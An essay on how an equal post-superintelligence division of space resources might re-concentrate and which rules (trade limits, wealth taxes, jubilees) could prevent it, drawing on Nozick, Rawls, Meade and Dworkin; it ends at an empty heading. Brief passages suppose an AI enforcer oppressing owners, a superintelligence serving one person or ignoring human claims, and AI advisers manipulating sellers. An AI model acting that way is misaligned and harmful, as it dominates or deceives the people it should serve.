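# How an Equal Division of Resources Could Turn into Concentrated Power, and What Rules Could Prevent It

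## What an equal division is and how it could come undone

An equal division gives every person an equally valuable share of some stock of resources at a single moment. Roman reformers handed out public land in small plots, and Russia in the 1990s gave its citizens vouchers for state companies. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied the idea on a far larger scale. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task, could give people access to resources that nobody owns yet, from the sunlight that passes between the planets to other galaxies. It might also be strong enough to act as an enforcer, a system that upholds the division and its rules and that no owner can overpower.

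A share is what one person receives on the day of the division. A holding is everything an owner controls at some later time, including anything they have bought or won since. Shares are equal by design, but the division does not keep holdings equal afterwards. Re-concentration is the process by which holdings become so unequal that a few owners control most of the stock.

### Why divide instead of deciding together

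Without an agreement, unowned resources go to whoever reaches them first. *How to make the future better* gives the grabbing of unowned resources within the solar system as one reason to care about space governance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how this could happen beyond the solar system. Settlers would race one another and burn up the energy of stars to launch faster probes, and the outcome would favour groups that care only about acquiring more.

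If humanity instead decided collectively what to do with everything, a majority could override a minority that wanted something incompatible. If 60% of voters wanted one kind of civilisation and 40% wanted another, a vote could give the whole universe to the 60%. A division gives each side resources in proportion to its numbers, so neither has to prevail over the other. It also lets people trade. Forethought imagines a person on Earth who agrees to spend some resources on what a distant trading partner values, in return for the partner doing the same.

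Dividing resources also has drawbacks. Goods that benefit everyone, such as basic research or a common defence, are hard to fund when each owner can leave the funding to others. A division also gives a great deal to people whose goals their neighbours find repugnant. One reader of the proposal described below objected that large parts of the universe would pass to religious fundamentalists. Another reader answered that the likely alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values win, and that agreements to live and let live had ended religious wars before. That answer is reasonable for the past, but it is weaker if owners can instruct an AI to keep them and their descendants faithful to a creed forever, which no earlier believer could do.

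### The proposal in *AI 2040*

The most detailed recent version of the idea is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Its six writers include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its main plan, "Plan A", would delay superintelligence to 2040. In the meantime, it would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The writers present Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

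The division of space comes at the end, in an Epilogue and a separate supplement on space governance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says the team put it there because they worried that policymakers would find it too strange to read about which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

Under the Epilogue's scheme, people receive claims on space resources. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts one person's portion at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe "in expectation", because the claims work like lottery tickets. Owners may trade their claims, including for assets on Earth, so people who are already rich can buy other people's galaxies, including from those who have nothing else to sell. The Epilogue openly accepts that people who were rich before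 superintelligence would hold far more of space than everyone else, though everyone else would also be rich by the standards of 2026.

How lopsided that would be depends on the price. Suppose about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or two per person among ten billion people, and together they are worth as much as everything people own on Earth, say $500 trillion. Each galaxy then costs $25,000, so an ordinary share sells for $50,000 and a billionaire can afford 40,000 galaxies. At a hundredth of that price, the same billionaire can afford four million. The commenter who described the tickets doubted that this would happen, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners. That would limit how many galaxies are bought, but it would do little to determine who buys them. The type of auction also matters, since equality is preserved when everyone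 bids with the same budget but not when people bid with their own money.

The supplement contains several possible safeguards. One is a waiting period before people may sell, which the supplement describes as somewhat paternalistic. Another is to distribute the resources in instalments, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on, so that a person who sells everything early still receives something later. If each instalment were divided per person, owners would have a reason to increase their numbers, for instance by copying themselves, unless the rules counted all of a person's copies as one person. The supplement also suggests reserving 10% for people who behaved altruistically, banning slavery and torture, and putting an AI guard on every colonising probe to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others.

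All of this is a sketch. Replying to a critic under the announcement, one of the authors wrote that they wanted to show concretely what a solution might look like, and that in practice people should by then mostly be handing such questions to the AIs. The sketch is also in tension with the supplement, which warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the years before it jockeying for position. If the rich can buy up other people's claims after the division, people have much the same reason to jockey beforehand.

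### Hume's objection

David Hume set out the basic difficulty in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He grants that equality has an advantage, since departures from it take more satisfaction from the poor than they give the rich. But however equal possessions are made, he writes, "men's different degrees of art, care, and industry will immediately break that equality". ("Art" here means skill.) A government that tried to hold these qualities back would make the whole community poor. It could instead watch for every inequality as it appeared and punish or undo it, but that would take "the most rigorous inquisition", and so much authority would soon turn into tyranny.

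Hume also raises a puzzle. Where property is equal, power is nearly equal too, so it is unclear who would be strong enough to correct any inequality that arose. A superintelligent enforcer would solve this, because its strength does not come from owning a share. But it would not remove the fear of tyranny and may make it worse, since a system that can observe every holding in the universe can also oppress the owners. Forethought favours putting AI guards on all probes, but would probably oppose this if nobody could guarantee that the guards would keep to a short list of duties.

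Hume's claim counts against exact equality, but it does not establish that a small departure from equality grows into a large one, or how fast. If the best farmer in a village ends up with twice the average plot, the division is no longer equal in Hume's sense, but nobody has much to fear from the farmer. Robert Nozick later used a similar observation to argue for letting people trade as they please. That conclusion is easier to accept if the inequality stops at twice the average than if one farmer ends up owning the valley.

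### The routes to re-concentration

Differences in skill and industry could make holdings unequal, but the simplest way is for people to sell their shares. Some would rather have money now than a galaxy later, and if many people sell to only a few buyers, those buyers end up with most of the shares. For this reason, some critics would forbid selling altogether.

Luck can undo an equal division even if no one sells anything. Ventures succeed or fail partly by chance, and a division by lottery is unequal from the first day. If 20 billion galaxies were each given to a random person out of ten billion, about 13% of people would get none and about 5% would get five or more.

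An equal division could also become unequal because some holdings grow faster than others. Owners who save more, invest better or have advantages of scale increase their holdings faster, and even a small difference in growth rates compounds over a long future.

Fraud and manipulation transfer property by distorting the owner's judgement. A seller may believe a lie about what a share is worth, or give in to an AI adviser too persuasive for them to resist.

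Finally, owners can take others' resources by force or the threat of force. Because stars are so far apart, years or even millions of years could pass before anyone else learned of a conquest.

An enforcer that only stopped wrongdoing would act against fraud and conquest but not against sale, luck or unequal growth, because those involve no wrongdoing. Most of the disagreement over what to do is about these last three routes to concentrated power.

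### Measuring inequality, and telling it apart from oligarchy

Research on this subject often uses two measures of inequality, the top share and the Gini coefficient. The top share is the fraction of all wealth held by the richest people, such as the richest 1%. The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution in one number, from 0 when everyone has the same wealth to nearly 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It is the average gap in wealth across all possible pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the average wealth.

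Take ten people who own 100 units between them.

| Who owns what | Share of the richest tenth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 10 | 10% | 0 |
| One person has 55, nine have 5 each | 55% | 0.45 |
| Five people have 19 each, five have 1 each | 19% | 0.45 |

In both unequal villages, the average gap is 9 units and twice the average wealth is 20, so the Gini coefficient is 0.45. But one village has a single dominant owner, while the other has a poor half and a comfortable half in which no one can outspend the rest. The top share is therefore the first thing to check for concentrated power, because the Gini coefficient can hold steady even as one owner becomes dominant.

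Neither figure measures oligarchy, in which a few owners can use their wealth to control other people or the rules. The villager with 55 units is an oligarch if those units include the only well, or if votes are allotted by wealth. If the other nine villagers can live comfortably on what they have, and changing the rules takes eight votes that can't be bought, the villager can use the 55 units to buy a bigger house but not to control the others or the rules.

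With enough growth, even the people with the least need not be poor in any ordinary sense. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the example of American billionaires donating 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would have to double 16 times for the gift to equal $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would not take long in an economy that doubles every few months. The essay's concern is not material comfort. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the good case as a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, and considers why it might still seem wrong for a handful of immortal trillionaires to own most of the cosmos forever.

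Inequality could matter a good deal even without oligarchy. Extra mansions add little after the first few, but if energy can be converted into computation, and computation into years of conscious life, an owner of a thousand galaxies might live roughly a thousand times as long as an owner of one. This is a concern about fairness, and its remedy may differ from the remedy for domination. The risk of domination depends heavily on how the enforcer's rules can change. If people can amend them by vote, the wealthy can use their resources to influence voters. Making the rules impossible to amend would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting mistakes.

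### Whether human property would survive

A fair division is worth designing only if the enforcer honours human property. Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies*, from January 2026, rejects the idea that company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies, and attributes the belief to "a huge lack of imagination". *Dos Capital* lists the unstated assumptions behind a forecast of ever-growing inequality among humans, including that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they keep investing sensibly when other minds far outmatch theirs, and that property claims hold indefinitely and at any scale.

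*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that before the Industrial Revolution a small landowning class held nearly all the capital, ran politics and lived off rents. It doubts that humanity would fare better in that position than the aristocracy did once industry arrived. This is a stronger objection to relying on ownership alone than to a division backed by an enforcer. Landowners lost their position largely because factories created wealth that no title to land covered, whereas a division of all the matter and energy within reach would cover the inputs of any new industry. Still, an enforcer can protect a title without ensuring that its owner understands it. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* makes this point about ordinary investors, who need good information as well as courts that will defend their stake.

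None of this resolves Lermen's doubt about whether such an enforcer would exist. A superintelligence might care nothing for human claims, or it might serve one person. Commenters under *On Owning Galaxies* argued over whether the head of an AI company could take control for himself, and one asked for evidence that any chief executive has that much control over his staff. The people behind the galaxy proposal are not confident either. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows Plan A, and he does not expect anyone to work out in time how to give AI the right goals.

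## The case for letting people sell and trade their shares

Suppose an enforcer exists and honours human property. The simplest rule it could apply is to protect every share against theft, fraud and force, and otherwise let owners do as they like. One defence of this rule is that if a share is really yours, you have a right to sell it. Another is that trade moves resources to the people who value them most. The two defences lead to different conclusions about how far the enforcer should go in correcting inequality.

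### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

The best-known argument from rights appears in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks readers to start from the distribution they think most just, such as equal shares, and calls it D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket, which fans drop into a box with his name on it. A million people attend over the season, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick calls this new distribution D2.

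Nozick argues that D2 is just if D1 was. The fans were entitled to their money in D1, which must include a right to spend it ("what was it for if not to do something with?"), and each of them chose to pay Chamberlain. People who stayed at home still have what they had before. No third party had a claim on the fans' money before they paid it to Chamberlain, so none has a claim on it afterward. If D2 is just even though it is unequal, justice does not require holdings to stay equal.

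Nozick concludes more generally that no pattern of distribution can last without "continuous interference" in people's lives. An enforcer would have to stop people from making transfers, or keep taking back what others had chosen to give them. Nozick argues that people could preserve the pattern voluntarily only if they all wanted to, knew which of their actions would upset it, and could coordinate with strangers. A superintelligence could help with the information and the coordination, but some people would still want to make trades that upset the pattern, such as paying to see the game.

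Keeping holdings equal would require interference even if nobody traded. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, borrow an example from Eric Mack, a philosopher who has long defended views like Nozick's. If your neighbours squander what they have while you save, a strict rule of equality gives them a claim on your savings. Likewise, an owner who used up a galaxy's stars early would have a claim on the stars of an owner who saved theirs.

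However, some patterns take less interference to maintain than others. A philosophy teacher at Pomona College objects in course notes that most patterns would not stop anyone from paying to watch basketball. Suppose Chamberlain and his million fans start with $10,000 each. After the season he has 26 times his starting amount, but only 0.0026% of the total. A rule that nobody may own more than 1% of the total would not affect him for about 400 seasons, by which time each fan would have paid him $100. Nozick has a strong case against enforcing exact equality. A 1% ceiling would restrict liberty far less, though he would still object to it because he thinks the last voluntary payment is as legitimate as the first.

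Nozick also claims that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor", since taking the earnings of some hours of work is like taking the hours. This argument has less force against a levy on galaxies than against a tax on Chamberlain, who had to play for his money. An owner who received a galaxy in the division did not work for it, and a levy on it need not take any hours of anyone's life.

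### The limits Nozick accepts

In Nozick's theory, a holding of any size is just only if its owner acquired it justly, either from nature or from someone who was entitled to it. He rules out theft, fraud, enslavement and the forcible exclusion of competitors. He says past injustice that has shaped present holdings may need to be rectified, and he allows redistribution for that purpose.

The Chamberlain example assumes a just starting point. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), points out that buying and selling transfer titles but cannot create them, so someone has to justify the first acquisition. An equal division might provide a better justification than the actual history of property does. Nozick's argument is therefore more persuasive for trades between people who hold equal shares of unclaimed galaxies than for trades in the property people own today.

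The same point raises a problem for the galaxy proposal in *AI 2040*, which would let people buy claims to galaxies with assets on Earth. If part of a buyer's fortune came from seized land or slave labour, the purchase may be unjust by Nozick's principles. He leaves open how far back to go in correcting past injustices, and writes that he knows of no thorough treatment of the subject. Someone who accepts his principles could consistently favour free trade in galaxies while objecting to purchases made with wealth that traces back to such injustices.

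Nozick's other main limit is the Lockean proviso. John Locke held that someone who takes an unowned thing must leave "enough and as good" for others. In Nozick's version, taking something does not create a full property right if it makes people worse off because they can no longer use the thing freely. The proviso also limits purchases, so a person may not buy all the drinkable water in the world, just as he may not claim it all. If every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought was not his fault.

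Nozick expects the proviso to matter very rarely, because the price of what is left rises as someone buys up the supply. But he imagines a buyer avoiding this by making secret bids to all the owners at once, so that each sells believing they can easily buy more from the others. This would have been hard to do in 1974, but a buyer with enough AI agents might be able to approach every shareholder on Earth at once.

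Even a strictly enforced proviso would let one buyer own almost the whole universe, as long as the sellers were no worse off than if nobody had appropriated anything. Nozick uses this baseline, and he says it is so low that only something like a catastrophe would push people below it. A person who sells two galaxies for $50,000 and lives comfortably on Earth is no worse off than if the galaxies had stayed out of everyone's reach.

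### Cohen's reply and the best answer to it

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen first replied to Nozick in the 1970s, in an essay that became a chapter called *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (published online in 2009). He argues that the fans agree to less than Nozick supposes. A fan who willingly pays 25 cents to see the game may not want Chamberlain to have a quarter of a million dollars, and may prefer the money to go elsewhere. The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), on Philosophy, et cetera, similarly argues that the fans should be free to spend their money on the game, but that this doesn't give Chamberlain a right to receive it.

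Cohen argues that fans should care where their money goes because wealth can give its owner "an unacceptable amount of power over others". But a single fan who stays home misses the game and deprives Chamberlain of only 25 cents, so a million people could all prefer a world in which he was less powerful and still all buy tickets. Similarly, someone who refuses to sell a galaxy to a buyer who already owns a billion galaxies would barely affect the buyer's power. Every sale can therefore be voluntary even if most of the sellers would have voted against the overall result.

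Cohen also argues that the transaction affects third parties. They keep the same holdings, but what they can do with them depends on what others have. Chamberlain can now outbid someone who never went to a game for a house they both want. The resulting fortunes will also affect people born later, who had no chance to object.

Nozick could reply that a trade can affect people without wronging them. He already holds that a seller has no complaint when a competitor opens for business, even if the seller loses income. This is a good answer to the person who loses the house, but a weaker one to someone whose employer, landlord and newspaper all belong to the same owner.

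Rodgers and Rodgers have a better reply. They point out that Nozick's proviso covers transfers as well as first acquisitions, so he does take the combined effect of many trades into account. They add Mack's self-ownership proviso, which forbids people to use even legitimate holdings in ways that severely nullify others' ability to use their talents and energies in the world. This proviso restricts how owners use their holdings without capping how much they may own. For example, someone could buy every spaceport but would not be allowed to use them to strand everyone else on Earth.

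I think this is the strongest answer available to a defender of free trade, because it targets domination directly and leaves harmless fortunes alone.

Its weakness is that someone can hold a great deal of power without severely nullifying anyone. An owner who pays for every election campaign may decide what the rules will be, even though other people remain free to work, trade and vote.

Rodgers and Rodgers respond to the philosopher Gordon Barnes, who argues that many innocent trades could add up to extreme inequality that harms people. Mack had asked why anyone should think the side effects of such fortunes would be bad on balance, and Barnes replies that Mack gives no evidence that they would be good. Each is right that the other has more to prove. Part of the dispute is empirical, because it depends on how far voluntary trades concentrate wealth and on what that wealth can buy.

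### The case from efficiency

A defender of trade can argue from its results without accepting Nozick's account of rights. *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, takes this approach in defending markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. It relies on two theorems of welfare economics. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Any such outcome can also be reached through markets, given a suitable starting distribution.

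Supporters of letting people trade their shares argue that trade moves resources to the users who value them most, whoever owned them first. Early owners don't necessarily keep their lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource also gives others a reason to invent substitutes.

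These examples offer limited reassurance about galaxies. The US government broke up Standard Oil, as Goldstein and Salib note, so its decline does not show what markets would have done alone. A company can also lose its lead while its shareholders keep their fortunes in other investments. And although inventors can replace oil with another source of energy and find ways to do more with less, they cannot replace matter and energy in general.

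"Value" here means willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. A billionaire who would pay $30,000 for a galaxy on a whim outbids a family who want it badly but can raise only $20,000. Goldstein and Salib accept that an outcome that is efficient in this sense may not maximize welfare, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. To address this, they would tax the rich and transfer money to the poor. They would also let democracies break up firms with too much market power. Nozick would say that most such redistribution violates rights.

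Goldstein and Salib do not favour an equal division. They think property works best in clear, individual, medium-sized bundles, even if people get them by arriving first. One reason they give is that very finely divided ownership leads to hold-outs, and they cite a 1998 article by the legal scholar Michael Heller on the "anticommons". An anticommons is a resource that goes to waste because too many people can block its use, whereas a commons tends to be overused because too many people can use it. Heller's main example was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the street outside, because several parties held rights over each shop and any of them could stop the others from using it.

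Suppose a solar collector needs 100 people's shares of sunlight. Each share is worth 1 to its owner, and the 100 together are worth 200 to the builder. If the builder pays 1.5 for each, everyone gains. But once 99 owners have signed at that price, the last can demand up to 51.5 before the builder loses money, so everyone wants to sign last. Even if nobody holds out for a higher price, a few stubborn owners can stop the project. If each owner independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, all 100 agree only 37% of the time. With 1,000 owners, the chance is about one in 23,000.

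How serious this problem is depends on what people receive. Someone who owned two whole galaxies would rarely need anyone else's consent to use them. If people instead received ten billion slivers of the sun's output, using that output could require consent from many owners, and a ban on selling would make the problem worse unless owners could still lease or pool their slivers.

Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to make bargaining much easier, which weakens their own objection to equal shares. If AI agents can negotiate ten billion contracts in an afternoon, small holdings are less of an obstacle. But easier bargaining would not by itself remove the advantage of signing last, so the enforcer might still need a rule that lets a large majority of owners bind the rest at a fair price.

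The rich may not be willing to redistribute, which is a harder problem. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich accept democracy, and the taxes that come with it, because the poor might otherwise revolt. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that elites would lose this incentive if revolution became impossible. They doubt that this will happen, since cheap and powerful weapons may spread to ordinary citizens and AI agents may make demands of their own. But an enforcer that nobody can overpower would make revolt hopeless. People would then need to write any redistribution into the enforcer's rules at the start, because they could not count on the rich to agree to it later.

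### Trade between people who want different things

Trade can make people richer, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that it could also let people with very different moral views each get most of what they want. They call this moral trade. In one of their examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible wherever it is, take every other galaxy within reach.

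Suppose Ruth and Omar each receive one unit of resources in the Milky Way and 100 units in distant galaxies. Ruth wants to live near her family and values a nearby unit as much as 1,000 distant ones. Omar values every unit equally. He gives Ruth his nearby unit for 50 of her distant ones.

| | Ruth's holding | Value to Ruth | Omar's holding | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 near, 100 distant | 1,100 | 1 near, 100 distant | 101 |
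| After | 2 near, 50 distant | 2,050 | 0 near, 150 distant | 150 |

By their own standards, Ruth is 86% better off and Omar is 49% better off. Omar now owns 74% of their combined resources, so inequality measured in units has risen sharply, although neither of them has any reason to regret the trade. If billions of people like Ruth traded with a few thousand like Omar, a tiny group would own most of the universe. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether that group could use distant galaxies to gain power over people in the Milky Way.

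People could also gain from trade because they differ in patience, attitude to risk, or the kind of star system they prefer. Some could share the same resources. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they might together create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

These gains shrink when neither side minds waiting and both value resources linearly, meaning each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. Suppose Ruth stops caring about location and, like Omar, values every unit at 1. Any swap that gives her ten more units than she gives up leaves him with ten fewer. They could still gain by finding a use of resources that serves both their aims, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely if each side's ideal is very specific. For example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either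 has to offer an environmentalist.

They also expect linear preferences to become more common, because very rich people may satisfy most of their ordinary wants and turn to things they can always use more of, such as happy lives or monuments to themselves. Much of the benefit of trade may therefore come from deals between people who still want different things, and a rule that delayed all trade for a long time could lose some of that benefit.

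Goldstein and Salib reply that even people with linear preferences can gain by specialising. One civilisation could improve propulsion while another learned to turn matter into computers more efficiently. The expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year, so faster ships would leave both with more resources. This is a good reason to let people trade, but a weaker reason to let them sell their shares outright, because the two civilisations could exchange designs and keep all their galaxies.

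MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to reaching a good future through trade. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right moral views, and the people outside that group who do have them may have nothing left to bargain with.

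## The case for correcting the distribution as it drifts

Nozick judges a distribution by whether the steps that led to it were fair. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Nozick was arguing against, thought the result could be unjust even if every step was fair. In his view, an equal division has to be continually maintained, mostly through taxes and limits on inheritance.

### Background justice

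*The Basic Structure as Subject* (Rawls, 1978) holds that a theory of justice should begin with a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, its forms of property and the organisation of its economy. Rawls argues that even if people start from a just distribution and make only free and fair agreements, as Nozick supposes, the combined results over generations will probably destroy the conditions that made those agreements free and fair. Wealth becomes concentrated among a few people, and others lose their fair chance at good positions and their say in politics. Rawls uses the term "background justice" for the institutions that prevent this.

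Suppose a thousand families own one field each, and every month a different family sells its field to the Harpers at the going price. The first seller can choose among hundreds of buyers and could find work on hundreds of farms. After fifty years the Harpers own 601 fields, and most people who want to rent land or find a job have to deal with them. The last seller has much less choice than the first, even if their contracts are word for word the same.

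Nobody used force or fraud, so a rule against them would not have helped. Asking sellers to consider the effect on the village would not help either, because one field makes almost no difference and no seller can foresee what the others will do. Rawls therefore wants two sets of rules. One governs individual trades and is simple enough for anyone to follow. The other adjusts the overall distribution from time to time, so that people can trade without worrying about how their trades affect it.

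One step of this argument is weaker if the enforcer is capable, because it could limit each trade according to the buyer's total holding, with a rule such as "no family may buy a field once it owns fifty". That rule would have stopped the Harpers. But it would do nothing about a family that grew rich because its land was more fertile, so Rawls's conclusion still holds for luck and unequal growth.

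Rawls also answers Nozick's complaint about continuous interference, using another example from basketball. In a professional league's draft, the teams that finished lowest choose first among the new players. The league does not cancel anyone's victories, and every team knows the rule before the season starts. Taxes can work the same way, because people can plan around a charge they know about in advance. This is a good reply to the complaint about interference, but it does less to answer Nozick's other complaint, that the tax takes what belongs to someone else.

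*The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) examines the argument's assumptions. Nozick counts a choice as voluntary if the people who narrowed the chooser's options had a right to do what they did. The Harpers had a right to buy each field, so on his account the last seller chose freely. To disagree, Rawls needs a more demanding idea of freedom, which he has to defend separately.

The argument also does not establish whom the rules should cover. It shows at most that people who belong to one economic system need fair conditions within it. Two people who own separate galaxies and never trade, vote together or quarrel might not belong to one system. Taxing one to benefit the other would then require a further reason, perhaps that both received their galaxies from the same division.

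### Spreading ownership instead of topping up incomes

The economist James Meade had already worked out what such institutions might look like in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He starts from a problem about automation. If machines do most of the work, the wage at which employers would hire all available workers may be very low, and nearly all income will go to property owners. A high minimum wage would leave many people unemployed.

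A welfare state could tax the rich and top up everyone else's income. Meade objects that the tax rates would have to be so high that they would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, and that property would remain unequal even if incomes became equal. He thinks unequal property matters because someone with a large property can live on it for a time and so "snap his fingers at those on whom he must rely for an income", while a person without property has to keep satisfying an employer or a public authority.

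The alternative is a property-owning democracy, in which everyone owns a moderate amount of capital. Meade imagines investment trusts that pool these small holdings to spread the risk. Work would become more a matter of choice, and actors and painters would work for people as rich as themselves instead of flattering wealthy patrons. Jackson's *Property-Owning Democracy* traces the idea to republican writers of the late eighteenth century. Rawls took the name from Meade and drew a sharper contrast with the welfare state. A welfare state redistributes income at the end of each period to those who have done badly, while a property-owning democracy makes sure that people begin each period with capital and education.

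The two systems differ less if the enforcer cannot be corrupted. Meade worried that people would depend on an authority that could withhold their payments. A payment that nobody can stop is nearly as good as property for the person who receives it.

An equal division would create a property-owning democracy on the first day. To explain why it might not last, Meade writes the growth rate of a person's property as

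growth rate = S × (E + V × K) / K,

where K is the property, E is earnings from work, V is the rate of return and S is the fraction of income saved. Take two people who each earn $50,000, save 20% of their income and get a 5% return. One owns $100,000 and the other $10 million. The smaller property grows by 11% a year and the larger by 1.1%, because wages are a big addition to a small fortune and a trivial addition to a large one. Remove the wages and both grow by 1%, so the richer person stays a hundred times richer forever. If the larger property also earns 7% instead of 5%, which fits Meade's evidence that large British fortunes got better returns, the gap widens to about 720-fold after 500 years. Full automation would thus remove a force that has helped small owners catch up. Crooked Timber's *Piketty, Meade and Predistribution* (2015) calls the book astonishingly prescient for taking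 up the problems of Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* fifty years early.

Meade's remedies are an annual tax on wealth and a tax on gifts and inheritances. He prefers taxing wealth to taxing the income from it, because a wealth tax discourages risk-taking less. Suppose two people own $1 million each, one in safe bonds that pay 2% and the other in new ventures that pay 10% on average. A 50% income tax takes $10,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second, whereas a 1% wealth tax takes about $10,000 from each. He leans towards taxing gifts and inheritances based on the total each recipient has received over their life. A rich person could then cut the tax by leaving moderate sums to people who had inherited little.

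If owners stop dying, however, a tax on bequests raises nothing, and the annual tax would have to correct almost all of the drift in the distribution.

### Dworkin against the starting gate

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that an equal start followed by free trade was not a coherent ideal. He imagined castaways on an island who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for the island's resources. The auction ends when nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own, a condition he called the envy test.

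Suppose the castaways then let everyone keep whatever they gain. Dworkin calls this a starting-gate theory and argues that it combines two incompatible principles. If equality is a reason why nobody should begin with more land, it is still a reason a year later, when the best farmer has more. If people are instead entitled to whatever their skill and luck bring them, it is hard to see why the first castaway ashore should not have kept the whole beach. Monopoly players start equal because they want luck and skill to decide who wins, but that is a poor reason to run an economy the same way.

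Left-libertarians such as Michael Otsuka and Hillel Steiner can escape the dilemma. They hold that everyone has an equal claim to the natural world because nobody made it, but that people own themselves and may gain from their own efforts. This view suits the division of galaxies, but it works less well once new people are born, since they have as good a claim to the galaxies as anyone. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the possible gap between earlier and later generations with a case in which investments grow a thousandfold in the first year after superintelligence. A person who saves half of a $50,000 basic income will have $25 million a year later, and someone who first collects the income centuries afterwards may never catch up.

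Dworkin does not want holdings to stay equal either. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of his book of that name, explains that he accepts that industrious castaways will end up richer than those who prefer leisure, as long as their talents are equal. He objects when the gap comes from "differences in ability of the sort that produce income differences" under laissez-faire (quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets*). To set the correction, he asks how much insurance people would have bought against poor earning power if everyone had faced the same risk. Taxes then serve as the premiums and fund the payouts.

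The teacher's notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* object that a choice someone would have made cannot show that they don't envy others now. A critical review from the Independent Institute says that the scheme would require continuous redistribution on a much larger scale than today's.

The scheme might require much less for shares of space. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, talent hardly affects returns, and holdings become unequal mainly because some people save more or take gambles that pay off. Dworkin lets people keep both kinds of gains. He could therefore leave untaxed a vast fortune built by a thousand years of saving, while Rawls would want to tax it because of what its owner could do with it.

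### Jubilees, debt releases and repartition

Some societies have tried to correct their distributions periodically. In the Book of Leviticus, every fiftieth year is a Jubilee, when land returns to the families that originally held it. The price of land must therefore depend on the number of harvests left before the next Jubilee. A field that yields 10 shekels a year would sell for 400 shekels forty years before the Jubilee and for 50 shekels five years before. In effect, families could lease out their land but never sell it permanently. Historians have no firm evidence that anyone carried out a full Jubilee, so it may have been an ideal that was never fully put into practice.

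Deuteronomy orders creditors to cancel debts every seventh year and warns them not to refuse loans to the poor as the date approaches. According to the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 AD, people did refuse to lend, and the sage Hillel responded by introducing a document that let creditors collect after the cancellation date. Scheduled cancellations may therefore discourage lending beforehand, and the poor are often the ones who need loans.

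Babylonian kings avoided part of this problem because they acted at irregular intervals, often when they came to the throne. Their edicts cancelled farmers' debts and freed people whom debt had forced into bondage, but left commercial loans alone. Lenders tried to get around the edicts by passing off ordinary loans as business deals, and an edict of King Ammisaduqa, from the seventeenth century BC, ordered creditors who did this to repay six times the sum or die. The king could enforce this because his power did not depend on the creditors, and he had his own reason to do so, since a farmer in bondage to a lender was less use to him as a taxpayer or soldier. Hume asked who would be strong enough to correct inequality among equals, but Babylon relied on a king who was far more powerful than his subjects.

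The Russian peasant commune went further than cancelling debts and redivided the land. After serfdom ended in 1861, many communes periodically reassigned strips of farmland based on the number of workers or people in each household. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron and others blamed redivision for the backwardness of Russian farming, since a family has little reason to drain or manure a strip that a neighbour may soon receive. Other historians doubt that the effect was large. Many communes went decades without a general redivision, some compensated families for improvements, and an 1893 law required at least twelve years between redivisions. The economist Paul Gregory's estimates also show farm output growing faster before the First World War than the older account suggests. Small, scattered plots and shared responsibility for taxes may also have held farming back, so it is hard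 to tell how much harm redivision did on its own.

An enforcer could avoid some of these difficulties by charging owners according to the value of their holdings and leaving the holdings in place. The owner of an improved galaxy would then pay somewhat more but would keep it. Distance is a newer problem, because the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away and nobody there could respond to a decision on Earth for millions of years. The enforcer's local guards would need to carry the schedule of charges with them from the start.

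### Wealth and power under an incorruptible enforcer

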